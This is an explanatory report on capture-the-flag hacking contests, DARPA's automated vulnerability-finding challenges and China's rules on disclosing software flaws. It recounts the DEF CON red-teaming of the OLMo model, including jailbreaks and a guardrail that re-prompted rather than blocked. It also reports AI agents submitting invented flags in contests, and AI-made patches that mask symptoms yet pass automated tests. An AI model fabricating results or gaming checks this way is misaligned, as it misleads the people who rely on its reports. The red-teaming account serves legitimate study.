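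Cary and Benincasa also describe the experience of Matt, an American student who went to China for the RealWorldCTF contest. Two women, one of whom he recognised from the contest staff, paid for his group's dinner and asked for his contact details. He gave them an internet phone number, which later received an image file. He deleted the number from his account without ever opening the file. Cary and Benincasa consider this an approach by Chinese intelligence. That is plausible, but the evidence is only Matt's account and the unopened file.

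Other governments also use CTFs to develop talent. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that South Korea's science ministry and internet security agency announced that six teams with mentors or graduates of a national training programme had reached the 2026 DEF CON final. Two of them came second and third. DARPA has held the finals of both its automated contests at DEF CON.

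The contests also differ, less visibly, in who keeps the records. Beijing Integrity Tech supplies the simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for at least 26 of the Chinese contests. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had seized a network of hijacked devices run by the company, and American agencies accused the company of compromising more than 260,000 devices. A range operator can store every attack players try and every defence that stops one. Order of the Overflow gave this kind of record to everybody, whereas Integrity Tech can learn from it privately. Cary and Benincasa think this probably helped the company's hacking but say the extent is unclear.

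### Two contests without write-ups

Cary and Benincasa found no write-ups for two of the recurring contests. One is CTFWar, hosted by a training base that the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau set up with a Beijing university. They found no secrecy agreement for CTFWar, so the lack of write-ups might have a mundane explanation.

The other is the Zhujian Cup. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research, first held it on 30 and 31 December 2023, and state media reported that 200 students from 29 universities took part. Entrants filled in a political background check and signed a pledge not to disrupt the target systems, reveal the tasks, or publish or exploit any vulnerabilities they discovered. They also pledged to help delete the data they had taken and to remove any backdoors (hidden ways back in).

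An ordinary cyber range has no stolen data to delete. Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students attacked a real intelligence target, and they point to earlier contests at Chinese universities with apparent links to state hacking. They acknowledge they have no conclusive proof. The pledge refers to "authorized" targets, which could also mean a drill against a consenting Chinese organisation. Either way, the targets were probably real, and the pledge gives the organiser control over any flaws the students found. That makes the Zhujian Cup the clearest exception among the Chinese CTFs, though it is one contest in 54.

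### Hackers test a language model

DEF CON also lets visitors attack AI models in public, and in this case there is a vendor to notify of the flaws. In August 2024 the convention's AI Village, a volunteer group, held an exercise on OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the vendor's side, described the results in *To Err is AI* (2024).

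The exercise used a model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. In it, the organisers claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that a second model, WildGuard, would guard against harmful uses. They deliberately made these claims too ambitious and invited people to disprove them. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety-research organisation, judged whether each problem was significant, supported by the evidence and in contradiction with the documentation.

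A bug that lets someone order −100 stickers works every time, but a language model may answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next. The panel therefore wanted evidence of a systematic failure. Many participants instead submitted a single jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, and the panel sent most reports back at the first check.

To keep people interested, the panel introduced a $50 award for a single interesting prompt and kept $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer found both the original standard and the later change frustrating. After several talks with the panel, he produced systematic demonstrations and left with $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 the panel paid from a $10,000 pot.

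Another participant noticed that the card could be read as promising legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or made up, and the panel changed the card to exclude that use. While handling reports, the panel also found a weakness in its own set-up. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer.

This process is faster than Pwn2Own's. The vendor attended the event, corrected its documentation while there and published the changes. But a new model card doesn't stop the model from giving legal advice to someone who hasn't read the card, and fixes for the new jailbreaks had to wait for later versions of OLMo and WildGuard. McGregor and colleagues do not settle what a vendor should disclose about such flaws or when.

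The vendor's own staff also decided which reports counted, so they had an incentive to reject embarrassing ones. The software's logs of every prompt and answer limited this, as did volunteers who helped participants argue their cases.

### AI agents join the contests

By August 2026 the AI Village was running a contest in which AI agents had to find flags on their own once a run had begun, according to its *HalCTF*. Agents had already entered contests meant for people. Anthropic reports that in March 2025 its model Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, and solved 32 of its 41 puzzles.

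The best comparison of people with and without AI agents comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest held in November 2025 on the training platform Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) compares 958 human teams with 120 teams that used agents under human supervision. The teams with agents solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but among the top 5% of teams the advantage shrank to 1.69 times. The best human team solved all 36 puzzles, and the best AI team solved 32. Teams probably chose their own category, so keener players may account for some of the gap. Public models have also improved much since then.

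In Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark contest, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours two years earlier. Fifteen teams finished every puzzle, up from two. Hack The Box warned that the puzzles and the mix of competitors had also changed, so it could not say how much of the improvement came from AI.

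Michael Debono of the security company OtterSec, which has sponsored many CTFs, wrote in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026) that AI now solves most jeopardy puzzles on the first attempt, so a team's ranking increasingly reflects how much computing it can buy. OtterSec put up $100,000 for new formats. In one format Debono tried, teams took apart a shooting game and built bots to beat each other at it, so there was no single answer for a model to find.

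Results at individual contests vary. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reported that an AI entrant came 18th in the July final of South Korea's Codegate. One system's result in one final is weak evidence of what a strong team can do with the best agents.

Organisers have responded to AI in different ways. According to 이, DEF CON's 2026 qualifier restricted and penalised solving by AI alone, while its final allowed AI without limits. UMassCTF (2026) offered the same puzzles in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one. LakeCTF bans language models, but its organisers say in *The no-LLM policy* that they won't enforce the ban because they would rather trust the players.

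The student contest RITSEC did try to enforce a ban. Sylvie (2026), who led the design of its puzzles, reported that the organisers disqualified more than 100 of about 800 teams. The easiest cheats to catch had submitted invented flags. For example, an agent that failed to solve the puzzle Sticker Shop might guess flag{negative_quantity}, a plausible flag that no player would get from the program. Thirty-six of the world's top 50 teams entered, and all but eight were disqualified. Sylvie believes that Anthropic staff ran one of the disqualified teams and that staff of the Chinese company Z.ai ran another. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards.

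### Whether people publish less

The custom of publishing solutions has clearly survived, though nobody seems to have counted write-ups from year to year. Snyk's *Fetch the Flag CTF 2026* (2026) offered official solutions to every puzzle 11 days after the contest opened in February. Puzzles from an April contest at Purdue University are already playable in pwn.college's *b01lers CTF 2026*. The Brazilian team posted its solutions eight days after the DEF CON qualifier ended.

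There may be fewer good contests to write about. Kabir (2026), a former member of a top-ten team, argues in *The CTF scene is dead* that puzzle writers have less reason to spend weeks on a puzzle that an AI agent will solve in minutes. Kabir names Plaid CTF among the contests that have stopped, but its organisers at Carnegie Mellon University also belong to the Benevolent Bureau of Birds and may have been busy preparing DEF CON's contest. In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax reports that 80% of those who filled in a 2026 contest's feedback form held no grudge against AI, though the form would have missed people who had already given up on CTFs.

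Write-ups now also serve as proof of human work. RITSEC's organisers asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions. Honest players answered with enthusiasm and opinions, while most of the others submitted polished documents that a model had clearly written. *Chain of Thought F\*\*\*s everybody*, by Apvrille and Cauquil, lists submitting a write-up in place of a flag as a possible countermeasure. If organisers adopt it, teams will have to explain their solutions to score, though only the judges will need to see the explanations.

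Debono worries more about the readers. Beginners who failed at a puzzle used to read somebody's write-up and do better next time, but an agent now supplies both the flag and the explanation before they have struggled with anything. Published puzzles are also useful to the companies that build the agents. Sylvie wrote that nobody could stop AI labs from training models on the RITSEC puzzles, and did not think it reasonable even to ask them not to test models on the contest while it was running. Sylvie asked only that they stop submitting flags against human players.

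## DARPA's two automated contests: what was released

In 2016, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge at DEF CON. It was a capture-the-flag contest in which automated cyber reasoning systems (CRSs) competed without human help, years before AI agents began solving puzzles at the conference.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) describe a contest much like the attack-defence version of Sticker Shop. Each system received compiled programs without source code and had to keep its own copies running on a networked machine while attacking everyone else's. It could repair a program or filter its incoming traffic. The organisers hid where each connection came from, so a system had to judge a message by its contents.

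Given Sticker Shop, a system would have had to work out from the machine code that an order for −100 stickers pays the customer. It would then have added the missing check to its own copy and placed that order on its rivals' copies. The organisers also monitored whether each program still did its job, so a system couldn't protect its copy by shutting it down. In the qualifying round, which used more than 100 programs, a system scored nothing unless it repaired a flaw and left that program at least partly working.

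The programs were written for the contest and ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system that nobody used for real work, so DARPA could publish freely. After the final, it released the test programs and match data, and researchers have used the programs ever since to measure flaw-finding tools.

The systems themselves were riskier to release. The rules required each finalist to send DARPA a technical paper on its system and to demonstrate the system during a visit, but teams were evidently free to keep their code private. Shellphish, a hacking team with roots at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third and published its system, Mechanical Phish. ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, won with Mayhem. It kept the code private and turned Mayhem into a commercial product, with the US military among its customers.

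DARPA's first contest produced one tool that anyone could download and a better one that only customers could use. When DARPA launched its second contest in 2023, it no longer let teams choose whether to release their tools publicly.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) replaced the purpose-built programs with software that people rely on. *ATLANTIS* (2025), by the winner, Team Atlanta, describes the change as a move from laboratory demonstrations to tools ready for use. The most detailed account of the final is *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had the organisers' database and all seven finalists' code and talked to every team. They are not neutral, since they include members of Team Atlanta and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped DARPA run the contest.

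The organisers took 24 open-source projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. All were already in OSS-Fuzz or joined it. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that tests more than 1,000 open-source projects by fuzzing, or feeding a program odd inputs until something breaks. The organisers planted 63 flaws in private copies of the code. Most were handmade variations on old, published flaws, so that a language model couldn't just recall the answer. DARPA (2025) promised that the planted flaws would never enter the public versions.

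The contest then simulated software development. For each simulated release, a server sent every system the entire codebase and set a 12-hour limit. For each proposed change, it sent the change and set a six-hour limit. Of the 48 scored challenges, 32 were changes. Some contained no planted flaw, so a system could score on those only by finding a real one.

A system could send back four things.

- A proof is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave in a way the organisers can detect.
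- A patch removes the flaw and leaves the program's functions intact. The organisers tested it against the proofs of every team as well as their own.
- An assessment is a verdict on whether an alert from another security tool describes a real flaw.
- A bundle states which proofs, patches and alerts concern the same flaw.

The scored round lasted about 143 hours, during which no team member could help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

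### A scoring example

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. The organisers multiplied both scores by 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ twice the total time), so they fell steadily to half their value at the deadline.

Suppose the organisers plant Clipsoft's mistake, the missing length check, in a change to an open-source photo library, and the time limit is six hours. An hour and a half after the start, a system submits a photo whose title is so long that the library crashes. This proof of the flaw earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. Three hours after the start, the system submits a patch that restores the check, which earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. It also declares that the proof and the patch belong together. If that is right, it gains half their combined value, 3.125 points, and if it is wrong, it loses the same amount.

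| What the system submits | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof | 1.75 |
| Proof and patch | 6.25 |
| Proof, patch and a correct bundle | 9.375 |
| Proof, patch and an incorrect bundle | 3.125 |

As a last step, the organisers multiplied the total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were right. In the last row, two of three submissions were right, so the deduction is about 1%. If the system with the correct bundle had also sent in three patches that didn't stop the crash, half of its six submissions would have been wrong, and it would have kept 94% of its points, or 8.79.

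The scoring strongly favoured repair, as DARPA intended, but penalised poor submissions only lightly. Open-source maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after a project, have less tolerance for such reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the project's paid rewards for flaw reports in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-generated ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026).

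### The final of August 2025

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%) in 54 million lines of code. They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and produced patches for 11 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Press reports from the day, including CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, give 77% and 61% because DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it.

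At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. A patch took two hours on average, compared with 45 minutes in the final. These figures come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, the contest's manager, showed on stage. The projects and rules changed between the two rounds, so only part of the gain is due to better systems. The totals also combine all the systems' results, and no single system did as well.

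DARPA's best-known figure from the final is $152 per successful task, but each accepted proof, patch, assessment or bundle counts as a task, and several systems often succeeded with the same flaw. Carney put total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, which comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws found, planted and real. This overstates what a single buyer would pay, since seven systems searched the same code, and it leaves out two years of salaries. Still, $5,000 is a better starting estimate than $152 for the price of finding a flaw.

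### What decided the ranking

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to Team Atlanta's system running for the whole contest while others broke down.

| Place | Team | Points | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | Failed without warning on every challenge from one Java project |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Scored little after the third of seven phases |
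| 3 | Theori | 210.7 | Scored little after the fourth phase; many wrong submissions |
| 4 | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | Many wrong submissions |
| 5 | Shellphish | 135.9 | Wrong budget setting and other faults |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | A bug in its submission code cost most of its patch points |
| 7 | Lacrosse | 9.6 | Its central machine ran out of memory |

The trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori probably began with Wireshark, which takes up about a terabyte of disk space once a system has prepared it for testing. A system that didn't clear its disks could crash and score almost nothing from then on. Although the scoring formula was lenient about accuracy, deductions for wrong submissions dropped Theori from ahead of Trail of Bits to behind it. That cost Theori $1.5 million, the difference between second and third prize.

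Zhang and colleagues then tested how hard the planted flaws had been to find and patch. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, found 34 of the 63. They also gave two standard AI tools a working proof for each flaw and asked for a patch. Claude Code patched 33 and the other tool patched 31. They concluded that a system that only applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

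Language models helped with the harder cases. Fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 flaws in projects written in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where an input often has to be a well-formed document before the program will process it. Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Most of those were in proposed code changes, which showed roughly where to search.

The most worrying result is that some patches pass every automatic test and are still wrong. Human reviewers rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the other standard tool's. Some hid the symptom without repairing the cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. The more accurate contest systems still had error rates of 16% to 21%, so a maintainer has to read every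 patch.

### The duty to publish

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) make all prizes subject to a section headed "Open-Source Requirement". DARPA had revised its open-source terms in October and December 2023 and changed that section again in March 2024, when the contest opened. AIxCC (2025) later wrote that nothing in its scoring guide for the final overrode the rules.

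Publication was a condition of the prize money, including the $2 million that each finalist won at the 2024 semifinal, so the finalists were obliged to publish well before the final. This would explain why the four teams that won nothing in the final also published their systems. If the same condition had applied in 2016, ForAllSecure would have had to choose between its prize money and keeping Mayhem's code secret.

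The licence had to be approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under that definition, a licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the code for any purpose. A team could not, for instance, limit its system to defensive use or bar foreign armed forces from running it.

Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish released their systems on 8 August 2025, the day of the results. Carney scheduled the release of All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain's system for 10 August and the last two for 24 August. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven, along with the challenges, the competition software and the program that computed the scores. The duty to publish covers the versions that competed, and DARPA has announced no such duty for later improvements. The three winning teams told CyberScoop that they would put most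 of the prize money into further research or look for ways to commercialise their systems.

DARPA was more careful with information that could expose real flaws. It planned to release the contest's challenges and logs only in October 2025, once the maintainers knew about the flaws in their projects.

### What happened to the real flaws

At the semifinal, one system found a real bug in SQLite, a database engine used by billions of devices and programs, and its team reported the bug directly to the maintainers. For the final, DARPA promised to follow the Linux Foundation's recommended disclosure practices. Kudu Dynamics then coordinated the reports with the security company Ada Logics and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges security reviews.

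On the day of the ceremony, DARPA counted 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java. All 11 patches were for Java. Maintainers of systemd, which manages services on Linux computers, had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12, and a summary on the news site daily.dev gives 27 confirmed. Checking continued after the ceremony, which may be why the number rose.

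Most of these 25 flaws look modest. Many let an input crash a program by exhausting its memory or sending it into endless recursion. Only two, in curl and Wireshark, are listed as buffer overflows, the type of mistake in the Clipsoft example.

By the time Zhang and colleagues wrote, the organisers had reported all the real flaws to the projects concerned and were still working with those that had not yet released a fix. Maintainers therefore learned of the flaws before the public, but they weren't the first to know. The contestants received the records of their own systems, and the organisers, acting for DARPA, a defence agency, held everybody's. DARPA could therefore have known about unfixed flaws in widely used software before anyone able to repair them. There is no sign that it held any back, and it had said beforehand that it would pass them on. The systems also sent 1.9 million queries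 to language models, most of them on the servers of Anthropic and OpenAI, and some must have contained the code around a real flaw.

### From release to use

Seven months after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the code of all seven finalists and judged the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each depended on cloud services that DARPA had provided and later shut down. Team Atlanta's needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, were introducing their own remedy and so had reason to stress the problem. They also report that three teams had since published versions that run on one computer, and that a fourth had written instructions for running its system that way.

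Their remedy, OSS-CRS, is a common framework that runs such systems on an ordinary machine, caps their spending on language models and lets them exchange results. They moved the three flaw-finding parts of Team Atlanta's system into it, which took about one to four working days each. They then ran it on eight projects for up to 24 hours each, with a $50 limit on model fees. It found ten unknown bugs, three of them serious. If each project had a single run, the model fees came to at most $40 per bug, far below the cost in the final, but the $40 excludes the cost of the computer and of the people who checked the results.

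The maintainers responded more slowly. When the paper appeared in March 2026, they had fixed three of the ten bugs and confirmed another, but had not yet replied to the other six reports.

In April the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a branch of the Linux Foundation, adopted OSS-CRS. Diecks (2026) reported in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that Team Atlanta had by then used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. He added that the OSS-CRS team had reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found 20% to 40% of them wrong, although all had passed the automatic checks. OpenSSF therefore wants people to examine the reports and patches before maintainers receive them. According to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026), OSS-CRS is a "Sandbox" project, OpenSSF's entry level.

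Other finalists' systems have also found flaws. In OpenSSF's podcast *AIxCC Part 4* (2026), the hosts discussed bugs that the teams had found in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, which handles printing on many computers. According to daily.dev, the Fuzzing Brain system has found 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest.

In nearly all these cases, though, a system's builders ran it on other people's code and sent in the results. That shows the tools work outside the contest, but evidence that maintainers run them on their own projects is hard to find, even though DARPA and its partner agency for health research offered the teams another $1.4 million for building the technology into software that critical infrastructure depends on.

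Maintainers also have less reason to look for more flaws than they had in 2025. The OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026 that it was getting roughly 70 security messages a month, up from about nine. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. A system that supplies a proof and a patch with each report saves maintainers some of this work. But since October they have been able to get free scans, with nothing to install, by general-purpose models that have overtaken the contest systems. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the scheme.

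### Whether published tools arm attackers

An open-source licence makes a flaw-finding system available to everyone, including criminals and foreign intelligence services. Zhang and colleagues accept that detailed knowledge of these systems could help someone build malicious ones, but they argue that defenders can use them to stay ahead because the systems repair flaws as well as find them. A related argument is that defenders have the source code these systems need, and only defenders can issue a patch.

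Whether the need for source code favours defenders depends on the product. Microsoft could run a published system on the Windows source code, which criminals normally do not have, and DARPA meant the designs to work on private code too. For curl and PDFBox, which the contest used, the source is public, so an attacker can start the same search on the same day.

Patching is slow. In June 2026, only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 281 open-source projects had a patch, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Many of the reports were recent, so the share will have risen since, but a backlog that long gives an attacker with a similar tool plenty of time to exploit the flaws. Users also have to install the patches. At the AIxCC final, a US health official said that hospitals take 491 days on average to do so, and most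 other industries 60 to 90, CyberScoop reported.

Attackers also have more work to do than the objection implies. AIxCC called for inputs that crash a program, and it takes further work to turn a crash into an exploit that takes over a computer. Many of the real flaws from the final could never be turned into one. That work is getting easier, however. The Atlantic Council relayed Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each.

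The best argument for the defenders is that a project can run a system on a proposed change before any user has the new code. In the final, the language models helped most with changes to code. Open-source projects discuss changes in public, so an attacker may read the same proposal, but has nobody to attack until the release. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, told reporters he hoped projects would use the technology this way. This approach works only if maintainers run the tools on every change, and few seem to do so yet.

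How much the release helped attackers also depends on what they could have done without it. The systems' dependence on DARPA's cloud was a weak barrier, since Team Atlanta needed only days to remove it from its own system. A stranger would need longer, but a state hacking unit has the time. However, a unit with those skills could probably have built something similar, and by late 2026 a commercial AI model will often do better. No public report seems to link any of the seven systems to an attack, though attackers rarely reveal how they found a flaw.

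Keeping such a tool private does not remove the worry, because the public cannot check whether a military customer of Mayhem uses it to fix the flaws it finds or to exploit them. By contrast, anyone can inspect the seven AIxCC systems and run them on their own code.

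## Chinese law and the Tianfu Cup

The Chinese government sets rules for every hacking contest in the country, whoever funds the prizes. DARPA, by contrast, could make its finalists publish their systems because it controlled the prize money. China issued a notice on contests in 2018 and general rules on software flaws in 2021, both after Chinese teams had stopped competing at Pwn2Own.

### What kept Chinese teams away

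In September 2017, Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 complained about researchers taking flaws abroad. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study of how China collects software flaws, quotes him calling the flaws "important strategic resources". His complaint carried some official weight because he belonged to a political advisory board to the government (Insurance Journal, 2025). Chaitin, which said the government had told it to avoid foreign contests, planned to give priority to a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security (MSS).

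The office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which oversees internet policy, and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) signed the notice on contests on 5 June 2018 and published it that September. It therefore can't have kept Chinese teams away from Vancouver in March 2018. Cary and Del Rosso state that the MPS prohibited researchers from travelling to foreign contests in 2017, and Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Programs, Hacking Contests Power China's Cyber Offense* also reports a ban. But Cary and Del Rosso rely on two press articles from March 2018 for this claim, and nobody seems to have published a written order. There is good evidence that the teams stayed away and that the government told at least one company to do so. A formal police ban is a reasonable inference from this evidence.

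The notice contains no general ban on foreign contests. Businesses and individuals working on major state or military security projects must report to the police when they enter one. CSET's introduction to its translation calls this police "approval", but the translated clause only requires them to "report". *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)* (Creemers and Triolo, 2018) translates it as reporting "for filing", which sounds like informing the police rather than asking permission. Everyone else may enter, but nobody may give foreigners information about flaws that could endanger national security or the public interest.

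That was probably enough to rule out Pwn2Own. The notice doesn't define the public interest, and a Pwn2Own winner must give Trend Micro a working exploit for a product that people in China also use, such as Windows or the iPhone. Puzzles with planted flaws don't raise this problem. In OODA Loop's *The Tianfu Cup, iOS PoC Exploits*, a member of a security discussion group asks how a Chinese team could have played in Las Vegas in 2021 despite the restrictions. The wording of the notice may explain it. Benincasa follows Chinese players at the DEF CON contest until 2023, by which time some had joined international teams.

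For contests in general, the notice requires contestants to report dangerous flaws to the police and notify the product's provider. The next sentence prohibits anyone from transferring technical details without authorisation, but doesn't name who can authorise this. The duty to notify presumably includes permission to explain the flaw, since a provider can do little if it learns only that a flaw exists, but a cautious contestant might not rely on that. The notice sets no deadline for either report.

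### The 2021 rules, article by article

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the MPS published the vulnerability rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. They bind companies that supply network products (which include ordinary software and hardware), organisations that run networks, and anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still treats them as current law.

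| Article | Whom it concerns | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Everyone | Bans the use of flaws to harm networks, and the illegal collection, sale or publication of flaw information |
| 5 | Product providers, network operators, platforms that collect flaws | Must keep a channel open for reports and store logs of them for at least six months |
| 6 | Finders | Encourages them to tell the product's provider |
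| 7 | Product providers | Must verify and repair flaws, help users, and report to MIIT within two days; encourages them to pay rewards |
| 8 | Network operators | Must verify and repair flaws in their own systems |
| 9 | Anyone who finds or collects flaws and publishes them | Limits what they may publish, when, and what they may send abroad |
| 10 | Platforms and finders | Platforms must register with MIIT; encourages finders to report to government databases |
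| 11 | Organisations that look for flaws | Must guard against leaks |
| 12 to 15 | Offenders | Sets out penalties, mostly under the Cybersecurity Law |

Article 4 is less harsh than English accounts suggest. The Chinese text bans "illegally" collecting, selling or publishing flaw information, but The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* omits that word and summarises the article as making it illegal to "collect, sell, or publish" such information. A total ban would contradict Article 5, which requires companies to collect reports. China also has a legal trade in flaws. Cary and Del Rosso describe Vulbox, a commercial marketplace where companies pay researchers for flaws in their products. Vulbox also shares what it receives with a government-run database.

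### Who must report within two days

The second item of Article 7 places the two-day duty on the provider, the company that makes or supplies the flawed product, according to The Record and the law firms Han Kun and Garrigues. Finders have no such duty. Article 6, as quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), only "encourages" them to tell the provider. Article 10 also encourages them to report to the databases of MIIT, the police, the national response centre and the MSS.

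Many accounts misstate the duty to report flaws. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* says anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. Paganini (2021), in *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations*, applies the two-day limit to "white hat hackers", meaning researchers who look for flaws to get them fixed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote that companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover. Chambers puts the duty on network operators, although the regulations' article on operators does not mention reporting to MIIT.

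The invented Clipsoft case shows why the difference matters. Suppose the researcher who found the missing length check lives in Shanghai, and Clipsoft sells its program in China. She writes to Clipsoft on 1 April, and no article obliges her to tell anyone else. If the two days run from the arrival of her message, Clipsoft must report to MIIT by 3 April. The report must give the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical features, the harm it could do and how many users it could affect. If Clipsoft releases its patch on 10 June, the ministry will have known about the flaw at least 68 days before the public.

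DeSombre testified that the Chinese government learns of contest flaws before the affected companies do. For flaws found outside contests, the 2021 rules allow the companies to learn first, although the government still learns long before the public. MIIT receives a technical description of the flaw, so it also learns more than Trend Micro's customers do from their early filters.

The line between provider and finder is less clear for companies than for individuals. A company whose product contains somebody else's faulty component is also the provider of a flawed product, and Garrigues notes that it must notify the component's supplier immediately. Cary and Del Rosso read the duty more broadly, as covering flaws in products that a company merely uses.

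Cary and Del Rosso conclude that finders seem to have to report flaws in other companies' code as well. Their evidence is a case involving Alibaba. In December 2021, Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, the company's computing business, because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records of their activity. Alibaba doesn't make Log4j. The case only partly supports their conclusion, because Alibaba Cloud was a partner of the regulators and very likely had Log4j in its own services, so it may have had obligations that the researcher in Shanghai lacks. But other Chinese companies will have noticed the suspension, and some probably now report more than Article 7 requires.

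The duty also applies to foreign vendors that do business in China, according to Cary and Del Rosso. They found a handful of foreign firms on a list of companies that submit flaws in their own industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power plants. MIIT would probably struggle to enforce the duty against a vendor with no office or customers in the country.

### What finders may not publish or send abroad

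Article 9 covers finders who publish through websites, the media, conferences or contests. They may not publish a flaw before the provider has a remedy. If they think the public needs an earlier warning, they must discuss it with the provider and report to MIIT and the MPS, which assess the request. They may not publish programs made to exploit a flaw, or exaggerate the danger. When they do publish, they must include a fix or a way to reduce the risk. During major state events, they need the MPS's consent to publish anything.

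Much of this resembles coordinated disclosure, except that the finder, unlike the ZDI, has no deadline to enforce. If the vendor never fixes the flaw, a Chinese researcher must stay silent unless the ministries agree to a warning. The vendor has already filed its report, so MIIT can know about the flaw for as long as it remains unfixed.

Article 9 also prohibits giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's provider. The Shanghai researcher may therefore report the flaw to Clipsoft even if its offices are in Ohio, but she may not sell it to the ZDI, warn a foreign government's computer emergency team, or ask a friend in Berlin to check her work. Adam Segal described nearly the same arrangement in 2018, before any published rule spelled it out.

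The exception also makes the legal position on Pwn2Own clearer than the 2018 notice did. Trend Micro is a foreign organisation and, for nearly every target, not the provider. A mainland researcher who wins with an undisclosed flaw must give it to Trend Micro, which breaks Article 9 even if nobody has banned her from attending. She could still report a flaw in a Microsoft product to Microsoft without breaking Article 9.

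The Chinese state loses little by allowing this. Cary and Del Rosso point out that anyone publishing a flaw must coordinate with the vendor, which must then report it to MIIT. A foreign vendor with business in China that learns of a flaw from a researcher in Shanghai has two days to send the details to the ministry.

### Where a report goes after MIIT

MIIT's platform doesn't publish the flaws it receives. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. Cary and Del Rosso pieced together how it works from its help pages, membership lists and government purchasing documents. The platform has separate databases for general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology for government use, connected vehicles and mobile apps.

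| Who receives it | How it gets there | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Clipsoft files it | Article 7 requires it |
| The police ministry's information centre | MIIT passes it on | Article 7 requires it |
| The national response centre, CNCERT/CC | MIIT passes it on | Article 7 requires it |
| The Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau | It is a partner of the response centre's own flaw database | A published partner list; no public record of which reports it opens |
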